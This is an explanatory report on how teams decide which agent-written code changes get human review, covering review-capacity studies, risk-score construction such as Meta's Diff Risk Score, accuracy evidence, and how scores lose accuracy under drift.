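# Prioritising human review of agent-written code when risk scores lose accuracy

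## What has to be decided when agents produce more branches than people can review?

In code review, a second person reads a proposed change to a program before it joins the version that users run. This practice is under strain from coding agents, which are AI systems that take a written task, search a code repository, edit files, run tests and submit the result with little supervision. One engineer can start several agents at once, each usually working on its own branch (a separate line of work in the repository), but the number of people able to review the results does not grow as fast.

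A team that can't review every branch has to decide which changes get a deep human review, which get a light one and which get none. Some organisations base part of that decision on a risk score, which software computes for each change to rank it against others or to estimate its chance of causing harm after merging. Engineers fit these scores to data on past authors, code and reviewing, so a score can lose accuracy when any of these changes.

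### From task to merge

Suppose a company wants its password-reset page to accept at most five requests an hour from any one network address. An engineer describes the task in two sentences and gives it to an agent. The agent creates a branch, finds the relevant files, writes the limit and a few tests, runs the test suite and fixes what fails. Then it opens a change, which is a proposal to merge the branch. GitHub calls this a pull request and Meta calls it a diff.

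When the change is opened, a server automatically builds the program and runs all the tests, while other tools look for libraries with known vulnerabilities and for passwords left in the code. If a check fails, the branch goes back to the agent. Passing the tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because they cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and the agent wrote some of them itself. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a synthesis of industrial and academic evidence, describes a study in which many agent-written tests served more to observe the program than to fail when it was wrong.

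A person reads the change next. She may notice that everyone in a large office shares one network address, so the new limit would lock out a customer's whole staff. No test would catch this, because the tests rest on the same mistaken assumption as the code. She asks for a correction, the agent revises the code, the checks run again, she approves, and the change merges into the main line. The company then releases it, perhaps to a small share of users first. If the page doesn't work properly, engineers revert the change, which restores the earlier code. If the change has already harmed customers, the company has an incident. An escaped defect is one that passes the review stage and merges, whether or not anyone read the change.

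Triage happens after the automatic checks and before human review. It can take months to learn whether a triage decision was good, and sometimes no one ever finds out.

### What a reader contributes besides finding defects

Bhati lists several purposes that review has traditionally served together: finding defects, keeping to a common design, security, passing on knowledge, ownership, maintainability and accountability. In the example, the reviewer who approves the request limit also learns that it exists. She may know that another team wrote a similar limiter last year and ask the agent to use that one. The company can also call her if the page fails at night.

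Agent-written changes can start out with no particular person responsible for seeing them through review. The software-analytics vendor LinearB names this missing ownership as a main reason why they stall, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*.

*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents can meet all four of the goals it names for review (finding defects, enforcing style, transferring knowledge and keeping the team aware) at lower cost than people. It also calls mandatory human review of AI-written code an unstable compromise that gives the appearance of assurance while creating the next bottleneck. The paper draws on existing evidence of what agents can do and adds no new experiment. Its case is more plausible for style and many defects than for knowledge and awareness, which people have to gain themselves. Even if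 an agent writes an excellent summary, somebody must still read it, and that takes up some of the limited time people have for review.

A change with almost no chance of a defect may still deserve human review because it sets a pattern that later work will copy or touches a part of the system that only one employee understands. A score that estimates the chance of a defect will not flag such a change.

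### How short review capacity has become

Review capacity is the number of hours that competent people can spend reviewing in a given period. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, doctoral candidates in economics at Harvard, studied the pressure on this capacity in a 2026 working paper. They used data from Jellyfish, a company whose platform records the work of engineering teams. The data covered 300 million work events, such as commits (saved sets of edits) and pull requests, from more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software firms between 2021 and March 2026.

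TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* says the two economists identified when each firm first adopted AI assistants, which complete code that people mostly write, and when it adopted agents, which write and submit code from a prompt. They then ran a difference-in-differences analysis. This method compares the change in a measure at firms that have adopted a tool with the change over the same months at firms that have not yet adopted it, and treats the difference as the effect of adoption.

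After firms started using agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The rate at which firms completed issues and epics, the units of work tracked in planning tools, showed no statistically significant change. The share of changes that reviewers sent back for corrections nearly doubled. Reviewers and their AI tools left 35% more comments on each change, and the share of employees who reviewed code grew by 14%.

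Press accounts of the paper conflict on what rose by 49%. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* applies the figure to comments in its opening summary but to the time before merging in its main text. It also reports that the average review lengthened from 7.03 to 10.48 days, which is a 49% increase, so the figure refers to time. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* also applies it to time and gives 35% as the rise in comments.

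Those days are calendar time, including waiting, rework and repeated test runs, so a rise of 49% does not mean that people spent 49% more hours reading. The other figures give a rough idea of the load. With 23% more changes and 35% more comments on each, total comments rose by about two thirds, while the number of reviewers rose by 14%. But AI tools wrote some of those comments. By March 2026, 80% of the firms used some form of AI review, and Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that the tools wrote 23% of review comments and took part in 10.8% of changes. The load on each human reviewer therefore probably grew much less than the total suggests.

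The study's averages mix changes by people with changes by agents, so they apply to firms that use agents, not to agent-written code alone. By the end, 95% of the firms had adopted agents, leaving few non-adopters to compare with in the latest months.

Earlier results from the same project seemed milder. Jellyfish summarised a preliminary version, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, as showing faster coding but no significant rise in features shipped. It added that changes were moving through the pipeline faster in its own data. In a post from that period, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from a firm's first business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor, which they classed as interactive tools. The slowdown in review may therefore have come with autonomous agents more than with assistants, although the samples differ too much to prove it.

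Other data sets show a similar loss between writing and shipping. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate that the successive generations of AI tools up to autonomous agents raised commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which is so far below 1 that additional AI output is a poor replacement for human work at the later stages, and the slowest human step limits the whole process. In LinearB's benchmark of 2.7 million pull requests, agents' changes waited over five times as long for review as others did, ETN reports. LinearB sells tools for this problem, and the longer wait could reflect reviewers' reluctance to pick up agents' work as well as a lack of time.

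A team can also be short of review capacity when its review times look healthy. At Salesforce, code volume grew by about 30% and changes regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines, yet the time spent reviewing the largest changes levelled off or fell. Appajodu and Boyapati took this as a sign that reviewers had stopped engaging with what they approved, in *Scaling Code Reviews*, their account of the company's response. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), an interview and survey study, likewise reported pressure to review faster. They said the size and number of changes strained their attention and led to shallow or missed reviews. Some also found it hard to judge how deeply to read when they did not know how much of a change AI had written. Counting approvals will therefore overstate how much review a team performs.

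LeadDev, a media and events company for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe for its AI Code Review Report 2026, and 325 of them finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and so had a commercial interest in evidence of a bottleneck. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents* that 45% named review capacity as the single biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Half said pull requests per developer had risen by at least a quarter since their organisation adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown larger. Review cycles had slowed for 38% and sped up for 25%.

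Most respondents (82%) said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. However, 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. In 47% of cases, the organisation relied on agents to review the code those agents had written.

Of the respondents, 68% said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, and only 22% said that their organisation tracks escaped defects. The sample is modest and the first answer is an opinion, but respondents are in a position to know whether their organisation keeps such records. An organisation without them cannot fit a risk score to its own outcomes or find out whether a purchased one works.

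### The allocation problem

The task can now take an exact form. A team has H hours of review for the day and a list of changes. Each change has a probability p of being defective, a harm L that would follow if the defect escaped, a probability c that a reviewer would catch the defect, and a reading time h. The team wants to choose which changes to read so that the expected harm from escaped defects is as small as possible:

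expected harm = (sum of p × L over unread changes) + (sum of p × (1 − c) × L over read changes),

on condition that the reading times of the chosen changes add up to no more than H.

An unread change has an expected harm of p × L, and reading it reduces that harm by p × c × L. The team therefore wants to read the set of changes that gives the largest total reduction within the available hours. A risk score usually estimates only p. Reading in order of p is the best policy when L, c and h are the same for every change, but it may be a poor one when they differ. The formula also assumes that unread changes merge. If the team holds them back instead, the harm comes from a growing queue rather than from defects.

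### A day with 200 changes

Suppose a team's agents open 200 changes a day, 10 of them defective, and its reviewers have time to read 40. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose also that all defects do equal harm, all changes take equally long to read, and reviewers catch every defect in the changes they read, although in practice they would miss some.

The base rate is the share of all changes that are defective, here 10 in 200, or 5%. If the team randomly picks which 40 changes to review, each defective change has a one-in-five chance of being reviewed. On average, reviewers catch two defects and eight get through.

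A score improves on the lottery by putting defective changes nearer the top of the list. The usual measure of this is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the score ranks a random defective change above a random sound one. With 10 defective and 190 sound changes, there are 1,900 pairs of one defective and one sound change. If the defective change has the higher score in 1,520 of them, the AUC is 0.80. Ranking the changes at random would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

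The AUC alone does not determine how many defects land in the top 40, because that also depends on how the scores are distributed. The averages below assume that the scores of defective changes and of sound changes each follow a bell curve, with the same width for both.

| AUC | Defective changes among the 40 read | Defective changes merged unread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random choice) | 2.0 | 8.0 |
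| 0.65 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.80 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

A score with an AUC of 0.80 thus triples the number of defective changes that reviewers catch in the same 40 readings. If the AUC falls to 0.65, more than half of that gain disappears, but the reviewers are just as busy and may not notice. Even at 0.80, about 34 of the 40 changes they read are sound because the base rate of defects is low, so seeing mostly sound code gives them little reason to suspect that the score is failing.

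Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely predicted frequencies match observed ones. If the team collects 100 changes that each scored 7% and about seven prove defective, the score is well calibrated at that level. If 14 prove defective, it understates the risk by half. A score can rank changes well and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving a set of well-calibrated scores makes every prediction too low but doesn't change the order of the list or the AUC.

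Whether this matters depends on how the team uses the risk scores. If reviewers read the 40 highest-scoring changes each day, the scores only need to rank changes well. Many teams would find it simpler to set a threshold and send every change that scores at or above it to a person. On the day in the example, with an AUC of 0.80, a threshold of about 7% selects 40 changes. If the agents open 300 changes tomorrow with the same mix of scores, the same threshold selects 60, but the reviewers still only have time for 40. If a new agent version doubles the frequency of defects at every score, the threshold still selects 40 changes a day and the AUC barely moves, but the number of defective changes that merge without review rises from about four to about eight.

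## How are risk scores built, and how well do they work when new?

To build a risk score, engineers collect past changes, identify which ones caused problems, describe each change in numbers and fit a model that predicts problems from those numbers. Researchers call this just-in-time defect prediction because the prediction is made when a developer submits a change and still remembers the reason for it. Most of the evidence on its accuracy comes from repositories in which people wrote most of the code.

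### Labels from later fixes

A repository's history lists who changed each line and when, but not which changes were defective. Researchers usually infer this from later bug fixes using SZZ, a 2005 algorithm named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller.

Suppose the password-reset limit from the earlier example merges in March. In May, customers complain, and an engineer replaces the line that counts requests by network address with one that counts them by account. SZZ starts from her fix, which a program can find through a linked bug report or a word such as "fix" in the commit message. The program then finds the commit that last changed the line she replaced and labels that commit as defective. It labels commits as sound if they can't be traced back from any fix.

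If she had only added lines, such as an exemption for office networks, there would be no replaced line to trace. Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, ran into this problem with V-SZZ, a variant for security flaws. For the Linux kernel, they instead relied on the developers' convention of naming the commit being repaired in the fix's message. SZZ labels are quite noisy for this and other reasons.

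Companies that investigate their outages can get cleaner labels. At Meta, specialists review each serious incident and identify the change that triggered it. Amazon Prime Video requires engineers to write a report after an incident and link the commits responsible. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from those reports. But many defects never cause an incident that anyone investigates, so a model fitted to incidents will treat code with those defects as sound.

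### Features, model and threshold

The next step is to describe each change by features, which are measurements available when the developer submits it. Nguyen and colleagues list 14 features that have become standard. The right-hand column below gives invented values for the password-reset change.

| Group | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Lines added, lines deleted, length of the files beforehand | 48 added, 2 deleted, 900 beforehand |
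| Spread | Files, directories and subsystems touched; entropy | 3 files in 2 directories of 1 subsystem; entropy 0.92 |
| Purpose | Whether the change fixes a defect | No |
| File history | Earlier changes to the files, developers who made them, time since the last one | 12 changes by 4 people, the last 30 days ago |
| Author experience | The author's earlier changes: all, recent, and in the same subsystem | Depends on whether the agent or the engineer counts as the author |

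Entropy measures how evenly the edited lines are spread over the files. If a share pₖ of them falls in file k, the entropy is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ. If the three files contain 40, 6 and 4 of the 50 edited lines, the entropy is 0.92. An even split would give 1.58, and a change confined to one file would give 0.

A model then turns the features into one number. Logistic regression, the simplest common choice, adds them up with weights and converts the sum z into a probability:

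z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, and p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Fitting means choosing the weights b so that the probabilities match the labels of past changes as closely as possible. For example, if the weight for touching a file with an earlier incident is 1.2, and a change that touches no such file has z = −4 and a probability of 1.8%, then an otherwise identical change that does touch one has z = −2.8 and a probability of 5.7%. Other models combine many decision trees, so the effect of one feature can depend on the value of another.

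Finally, the team picks a threshold. Kurup and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.5 and chose 0.2, which best balanced catching risky changes against avoiding false alarms. Meta sets its thresholds by percentile, such as the riskiest 5% of changes.

Before using the score, the team needs to test it on changes that weren't used to fit the model. A common method is tenfold cross-validation. The researcher divides the changes at random into ten parts, fits the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. Because the split is random, a model fitted partly on changes from June may be tested on changes from April, whereas in real use no data from the future is available. Fitting the model on older changes and testing it on newer ones is much closer to real use.

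Features can also leak information from the future. The listed features of VCCFinder, a vulnerability predictor that Nguyen and colleagues examined, include the number of later changes to the same files, which is unknown when a commit arrives.

### From telephone switches to language models

In *Predicting risk of software changes*, Mockus and Weiss (2000) modelled the probability that each change to the software of the 5ESS, a telephone network switch, would cause a failure. Their predictors included the number of lines added, deleted and left unchanged, and how widely the change was spread.

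*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2012) established the individual code change as the standard unit of prediction and tested logistic models on six open-source and five commercial projects. Later researchers added code review data, and then used neural networks that take the code and commit message directly as input.

Bludau and Pretschner (2022), in *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction*, cite several studies in which models built on simple measurements matched or beat newer deep-learning models. They improved their own models by adding measurements of a program's syntax tree, which represents code as nested expressions and statements. Features of this kind were among the three most useful in five of their six projects. The most useful features differ between open-source and industrial projects, so a team can't safely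 copy another team's weights.

### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta's first statistical score was a logistic regression with about a dozen features, such as the number of files touched, earlier incidents in the same file or folder, and the author's experience. It did not take into account the content of a change, so a diff that only added comments could get a high score because it touched a file with earlier incidents.

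*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compared this regression with language models. The best model started from Code Llama, a public model for programming. Meta trained it further on internal code and past diffs, then fine-tuned it on diffs for which engineers knew whether the change had caused an incident.

Each fine-tuning example consisted of the diff's title, the author's test plan and the changed lines, followed by a single digit: 1 if the diff had caused an incident and 0 if it had not. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. Fine-tuning trained this model to put nearly all the probability after a diff on the two digits. To score a new diff, the system leaves the digit off and uses the probability the model assigns to "1" as the risk score.

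The researchers decided against asking a chat model for a risk score because it would score each diff without a stable scale for comparing it with others, and because long diffs leave little room for examples in the prompt. Kurup and colleagues tried prompting Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 at Prime Video. Sonnet 4.5 with a few examples caught 78% of risky changes, but only 16% of the changes it flagged were risky. It did better than Sonnet 3.7, and current models may do better still.

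The test at Meta split the data by time, using January 2022 to early May 2023 for fitting and July to early October 2023 for testing. Of the roughly 181,000 diffs in the test data, 305 had caused incidents, a base rate of 0.17%. The table shows the share of those incidents that each model would have caught by flagging the 5%, 10% or 50% of diffs it scored as riskiest.

| Model | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 50% |
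|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| Language model before fine-tuning on incidents, with a small classifier added | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| Language model after fine-tuning on incidents | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

Before fine-tuning on incidents, the language model did worse than a regression that did not use the code as input, so general knowledge of code was not enough. After fine-tuning, it caught about 129 of the 305 incidents (42.3%) in the top 10% of risk scores, compared with 85 for the regression. With so few incidents, chance could move the 42.3% by about five points either way. The language model also did better in a second part of the company whose code was not used in fine-tuning. There it caught 39.4% of 160 incidents in the top 10%, compared with 26.3% for the local regression.

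Even so, the top 10% contained about 18,100 diffs, of which only one in 140 had caused an incident.

The raw probabilities also can't be read directly as the real chance of an incident. Incidents were so rare that Abreu and colleagues resampled the fitting data to one harmful diff for every five harmless ones, roughly 100 times the real frequency. If the resampling was the only distortion, a raw output of 50% would correspond to a real chance of about 0.8%. The resampling doesn't change how diffs are ranked, so Meta's percentile thresholds still work.

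Meta has continued with this design. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a version built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which also gives a one-digit answer. Teams can use its score to block a diff, require another review or show a warning. The tool also highlights lines that may be risky, using the model's attention weights, which record how strongly the model weighted each part of the input.

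Meta developed the score to decide which diffs could go out during code freezes, the periods around holidays and major events when the company restricts changes. Meta (2025) says the score allowed it to end major freezes with little harm to users. About 20 internal features now use the score, including one that lets some low-risk diffs merge with no human review.

### What a good score leaves behind

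*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what the company optimises the score for with the example of flagging 10% of diffs and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. The 60% is not a test result, and it is well above the 42.3% that Abreu and colleagues measured in 2023.

Suppose 200 of 100,000 changes will cause an incident. The score flags 10,000 changes, including 120 (60%) of those 200, so 1.2% of flagged changes will cause an incident. The other 80 are among the 90,000 unflagged changes, a rate of 0.089%. A flagged change is therefore 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. This ratio equals (60/10) ÷ (40/90) for any base rate, so it doesn't depend on the invented total of 200. If the score catches the measured 42.3% of incident-causing changes instead of 60%, the ratio falls to 6.6.

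A factor of 13.5 is a strong reason to read flagged changes first, but a much weaker reason to ignore the others, which still cause 40% of the incidents. The unflagged changes look safe because there are many of them and incidents are rare, and most of that safety would exist without any score.

### A randomised trial of extra reviewers

A risk score that catches incidents in historical data would not necessarily have prevented them, because a reviewer may look at a flagged diff and still miss the problem. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which Meta tested part of the process between a warning and a prevented incident.

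The trial ran for five weeks and covered 15,794 diffs in the top 5% by risk score. About half went through the normal process. For the rest, a system called Risky Diff Reviewer assigned an extra reviewer with relevant experience. If the score was still high and no recommended reviewer had approved when the author tried to merge, a dialog prompted the author for a reason, and the author could merge after giving one.

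Diffs in the treated group received 6.2% more comments and went through 4.9% more versions, and authors abandoned 13% more of them. Although the procedure adds a reviewer, processing time rose by only 0.45% and reviewers' active reading time by about 1%. The trial could not show whether the abandonments stopped bad changes or the extra step put authors off good ones.

The most prominent result is a 9.56% relative increase in the share of diffs that finished below the high-risk threshold, as measured by the Diff Risk Score itself. Authors whose diffs drop below the threshold no longer need the additional approval, so they have a reason to lower the score whether or not the code becomes safer. Some edits will lower the score and make the code safer, but an edit that removes a pattern the model associates with incidents and leaves the actual fault in place also counts as a success in the trial.

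Paraspatki and colleagues call their outcomes proxies for review quality and do not list incidents among them. The trial was also rather small for measuring incidents. If the rates from the 2023 test still applied, about 70 diffs in each half would have caused an incident, and a reduction much smaller than a third would have been hard to distinguish from chance. The trial shows that a risk score can direct reviewers' attention while adding little time, but it is still unknown whether that attention prevents harm.

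Meta later ran a two-week trial on 5,372 diffs from the top 2.5% to compare two tools for choosing the additional reviewer. Engineers had complained that the existing tool often picked people without the right background. The new tool gave more weight to past comments and to experience with the files and the author. It led to 9.9% more comments from the chosen reviewer and 7.8% more approvals, but the total number of comments and the final risk scores did not change significantly.

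### Why published accuracy varies so much

The Prime Video results look far better than Meta's. Prime Video's best model, an ensemble of decision trees called XGBoost, flagged 79% of the risky changes (recall), and 93% of the changes it flagged were risky (precision). At Meta, fewer than 1% of the diffs in the top tenth by risk score had caused an incident.

Part of the gap comes from the base rate. One in 20 changes in Kurup and colleagues' data set was risky, which they say matches production at Prime Video, compared with about one in 600 at Meta. Their data set was also small, with 149 risky changes and 2,831 others, and they used tenfold cross-validation without splitting the data by time. They describe the data at one point as held out, but leave a test on later changes and a trial during live events to future work.

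On the same features, logistic regression reached a precision of only 0.12 and a recall of 0.20. The more flexible model could have done so much better because it captured complex interactions between features, or because it learned quirks in how the researchers assembled the sample, which would not recur in later changes. Its figures are best read as an upper limit until someone has tested it on changes made after those it was trained on.

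Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of test data can affect results. They collected over a million commits from the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg, and tested eight models for predicting which commits introduce security vulnerabilities. Earlier studies had commonly used only commits that introduced a vulnerability and commits that fixed one, treating the fixes as the safe examples. Most commits in real repositories do neither. Nguyen and colleagues ran the models with and without these ordinary commits, splitting the data by time in both cases.

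The researchers' main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which averages a model's precision over all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about the base rate. When they included ordinary commits in both training and testing, the average PR-AUC fell from 0.833 to 0.091 on FFmpeg and from 0.805 to 0.016 on Linux.

Much of the drop comes from the change in base rate. Vulnerable commits made up about a third of the simplified test sets, but only 2.5% (FFmpeg) and 0.6% (Linux) of the realistic ones, so the realistic averages are still about three times what guessing would achieve. The models also became worse at ranking, because a vulnerable commit is harder to tell from everyday work than from a security fix. The ordinary AUC, which does not depend on the base rate, fell from 0.88 to 0.74 on FFmpeg and from 0.85 to 0.64 on Linux.

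The models' ranking also changed. JITFine, a deep-learning model, had the highest PR-AUC on FFmpeg in the simplified test and one of the highest on Linux. In the realistic Linux test, its AUC was 0.497, no better than chance, while logistic regression on the 14 standard features reached 0.746. A team that chose a model based on the simplified results could therefore have ended up with uninformative risk scores. Standard remedies for rare outcomes, such as repeating the vulnerable examples or dropping some of the safe ones, did not help.

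### Predictors for agents' pull requests

Two 2026 studies apply similar methods to agent-written changes. Both use AIDev, a public collection of GitHub pull requests, and neither predicts defects.

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which of 33,707 agent-written pull requests would take the most review effort (*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*). They measured effort as the number of reviews and comments, and counted the top 20% as high effort. Their model used only features available when the agent opened the pull request. They fitted it on older pull requests and tested it on newer ones, where it reached an AUC of about 0.958. A team that read the 20% of pull requests with the highest predictions would find 69% of the high-effort cases.

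The size of the change accounts for most of this performance. A model given only the number of changed lines scored 0.933 in the same test. On repositories that were not in the fitting data, size alone scored 0.65 and the full model scored about 0.83. The 0.83 figure is more relevant to a team adopting someone else's predictor.

Dao and colleagues also fitted the model on all agents but one and tested it on the agent left out. They report an AUC above 0.95 but don't give a figure for each agent. The result is encouraging for a team that switches between existing products, but it is weaker evidence about future agents because the agent left out came from the same period as the others. OpenAI's Codex also wrote about two thirds of the pull requests, so any test on another agent used a model fitted mainly on Codex's work.

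The label is also limited because it reflects how much review a pull request received, which may differ from how much it needed. Developers merged 28% of the pull requests within a minute, presumably without much discussion, so these count as low effort.

In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) predicted whether maintainers would merge pull requests written by people and by agents. Their best model had an AUC of 0.676, only moderately better than chance. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.958, but predicting "merged" every time would score 0.957 because maintainers merged 92% of the sample. The researchers drew their test groups at random rather than by date, so even the AUC of 0.676 may be optimistic for future changes.

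Their models predicted effort poorly, explaining 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge. This doesn't contradict Dao and colleagues' findings, because picking out the busiest fifth of pull requests is easier than predicting the exact number of comments on each. Time to merge also depends on who is at work that day.

Review effort, likelihood of acceptance and defect risk are different things to predict, and a change can be high on one and low on the others. Renaming a function across 300 files gives reviewers a lot to read but may carry almost no risk. A one-line change to a timeout takes a minute to read and can bring down a service. Maintainers may reject a working feature because they don't want it. The password-reset limit was short and clearly described, so it would probably have scored as quick to review and likely to merge, but it would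 still have locked out a whole office.

The number of changed lines is almost enough to predict review effort in familiar repositories, but in the realistic tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a model that used only the number of added lines to predict vulnerabilities had an AUC of 0.59 (chance is 0.5). Acceptance depended most on the length of the description and the title. If a team uses an effort predictor as a risk score, its reviewers will spend their time on the largest changes, and small dangerous ones will go through unread.

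## Why do risk scores lose accuracy as agents and codebases change?

A risk score gives each new change roughly the risk that similar past changes had. The score works while the queue holds the same kinds of change as the old data and each kind goes wrong about as often as before. Both conditions eventually fail as people and agents keep altering the codebase. Drift can break them in three ways, and the right repair depends on which has occurred.

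### Three kinds of drift

Let x stand for the features of a change, such as its size and the files it touches, and let y be 1 if the change is defective and 0 if it is sound. P(x) describes the mix of changes in the queue, P(y) is the base rate of defects, and P(y given x) is the chance that a change with features x is defective. A risk score estimates P(y given x) from past changes.

The mix, P(x), shifts when different kinds of changes arrive. Suppose the company with the password-reset page lets its agents take on migrations, such as replacing every `datetime.utcnow()` with `datetime.now(timezone.utc)`. One such change touches 60 files, while the company's engineers rarely touched more than ten at once. If the model has learned correctly how risk grows with the number of files, each score is still right. More changes will exceed the team's threshold, but the team can raise it to keep the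 workload manageable. But the model had few changes of this size to learn from, so its scores for them may be little better than guesses.

The mix of changes also affects the AUC. If nearly every change in the queue is a migration of about 60 files, a score based mainly on size can't separate the bad changes from the good ones, even if its estimate of the group's overall risk is correct.

The base rate of defects, P(y), can shift even when defective and sound changes each look the same as before. Suppose a password-reset page should accept five requests an hour, so the program should refuse a request `if count >= 5`, where `count` is the number already accepted. An agent that writes `if count > 5` lets a sixth request through. If a new version of the agent makes slips like this three times as often, in changes of every size and in every part of the system, all the scores will be too low but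 will still rank the changes correctly. Rescaling the scores fixes their calibration. Lowering the review threshold doesn't, but it can still send the right changes to reviewers.

The link between features and defects, P(y given x), shifts when the same kind of change becomes more or less dangerous. Suppose the limit on password resets is in a settings file as `RESET_LIMIT = 5`, and an agent changes it to `RESET_LIMIT = "10"`, which is text instead of a number. For years the program checked its settings when it started, so automatic tests caught mistakes like this. Then engineers move the settings to a service that applies them to the running program without a check, and the same edit makes every password reset fail. The edit still has the same features, one line in one file, so it stays near the bottom of the list. Changing the threshold can't move it above changes that are now safer.

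| What shifts | Calibration | Ranking | Can a new threshold fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of changes, P(x) | Holds for familiar kinds of change, unreliable for unfamiliar ones | AUC may rise or fall with the variety in the queue | It restores the workload, but not accuracy on unfamiliar changes |
| Base rate, P(y), with defective and sound changes looking as before | Fails | Intact | Yes for choosing what to read, but only rescaling corrects the scores |
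| Link between features and defects, P(y given x) | Fails | Usually fails | No, a lower threshold only buys more reading |

In practice the shifts overlap. The base rate is the average of P(y given x) over the mix of changes, so it also rises when agents open more changes of a kind that was always risky. In that case the scores remain calibrated and need no correction. A team that sees more defects than last month therefore can't tell from the total alone whether its scores are still calibrated.

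### Two worked examples

Suppose defects rise from 1% to 3% of all changes and nothing else changes. A change that scores 2% should now read about 5.9%. The calculation uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. With π for the base rate, Bayes' rule gives

p / (1 − p) = [π / (1 − π)] × [P(x given defective) / P(x given sound)].

The second bracket stays the same, because defective and sound changes look as they did before. The first rises from 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101 to 0.03/0.97 = 0.0309, which multiplies every change's odds of being defective by 3.06. A score of 2% corresponds to odds of 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204. Multiplying by 3.06 gives odds of 0.0625, which is a probability of 0.0625/1.0625, or 5.9%.

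The same step turns a score of 0.5% into 1.5% and a score of 10% into 25%. All the odds grow by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. A team that wants to read every change with a real risk of at least 5% has to lower its threshold on the old scores from 5% to 1.7%. If it has no time for the extra reading, it can only review from the top of the same list, and about three times as many defects escape.

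When the link between features and defects weakens, a score can miss more defects even though reviewers read as many changes as before. In Meta's illustration, a score catches 60% of incident-causing changes by flagging 10% of all changes. If it still flagged 10% but caught only 30%, misses would rise from 40 to 70 in every 100 incidents. A flagged change would then be (30/10) ÷ (70/90), or 3.9, times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, down from 13.5 times.

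Lowering the threshold helps, but the team has to read many more changes. If incidents are rare and the scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier table, the decline corresponds to a fall in AUC from about 0.86 to 0.70. The team would then have to read about 31% of all changes, instead of 10%, to catch 60% again.

When incidents become more common and the score catches a smaller share of them, the two effects multiply. If 100,000 changes lead to 200 incidents and the original score catches 60% of them, it misses 80. If incidents triple to 600 and the score catches only 30%, it misses 420.

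### How scores aged on human commits

Researchers measured drift on human commits well before agents were common. In *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?*, McIntosh and Kamei (2018) studied 37,524 changes made from 2011 to early 2014 to two fast-moving open-source projects, Qt (a toolkit for building user interfaces) and OpenStack (a system for running cloud services). They used most of the standard features and added reviewer experience and measures of the review process, such as the number of comments. They labelled the changes using SZZ.

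The researchers divided each history into three-month periods and, separately, into six-month periods. For each period, they fitted a logistic regression that allowed for nonlinear effects and tested it on every later period. They also fitted models to all the data up to a given date. Besides the AUC, they computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). A lower Brier score is better.

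Both measures were considerably worse one year after fitting, and models fitted to a longer history did not stay accurate for longer. The importance of features also varied between periods. Size mattered most in most periods, but the models consistently over- or underestimated its later importance. McIntosh and Kamei advise refitting on data from the last three months.

Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2021) repeated the OpenStack half of the study in *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* and put the original loss after a year at 3 to 34 AUC points, where one point is 0.01. They suspected that bad labels explained part of this wide range. Two raters read the 1,880 issue reports behind the data and judged that 29.1% did not describe bugs and another 11.3% described bugs with an outside cause, such as a change in somebody else's software. No commit in the repository had introduced those outside-cause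 bugs, but SZZ had still attributed them to commits there.

Removing the externally caused bugs raised the AUC by up to 16 points and narrowed the loss after a year to between 8 and 19 points, so some of the apparent drift was noise in the labels. Most of the remaining models still lost accuracy, and the data still included the reports that weren't about bugs.

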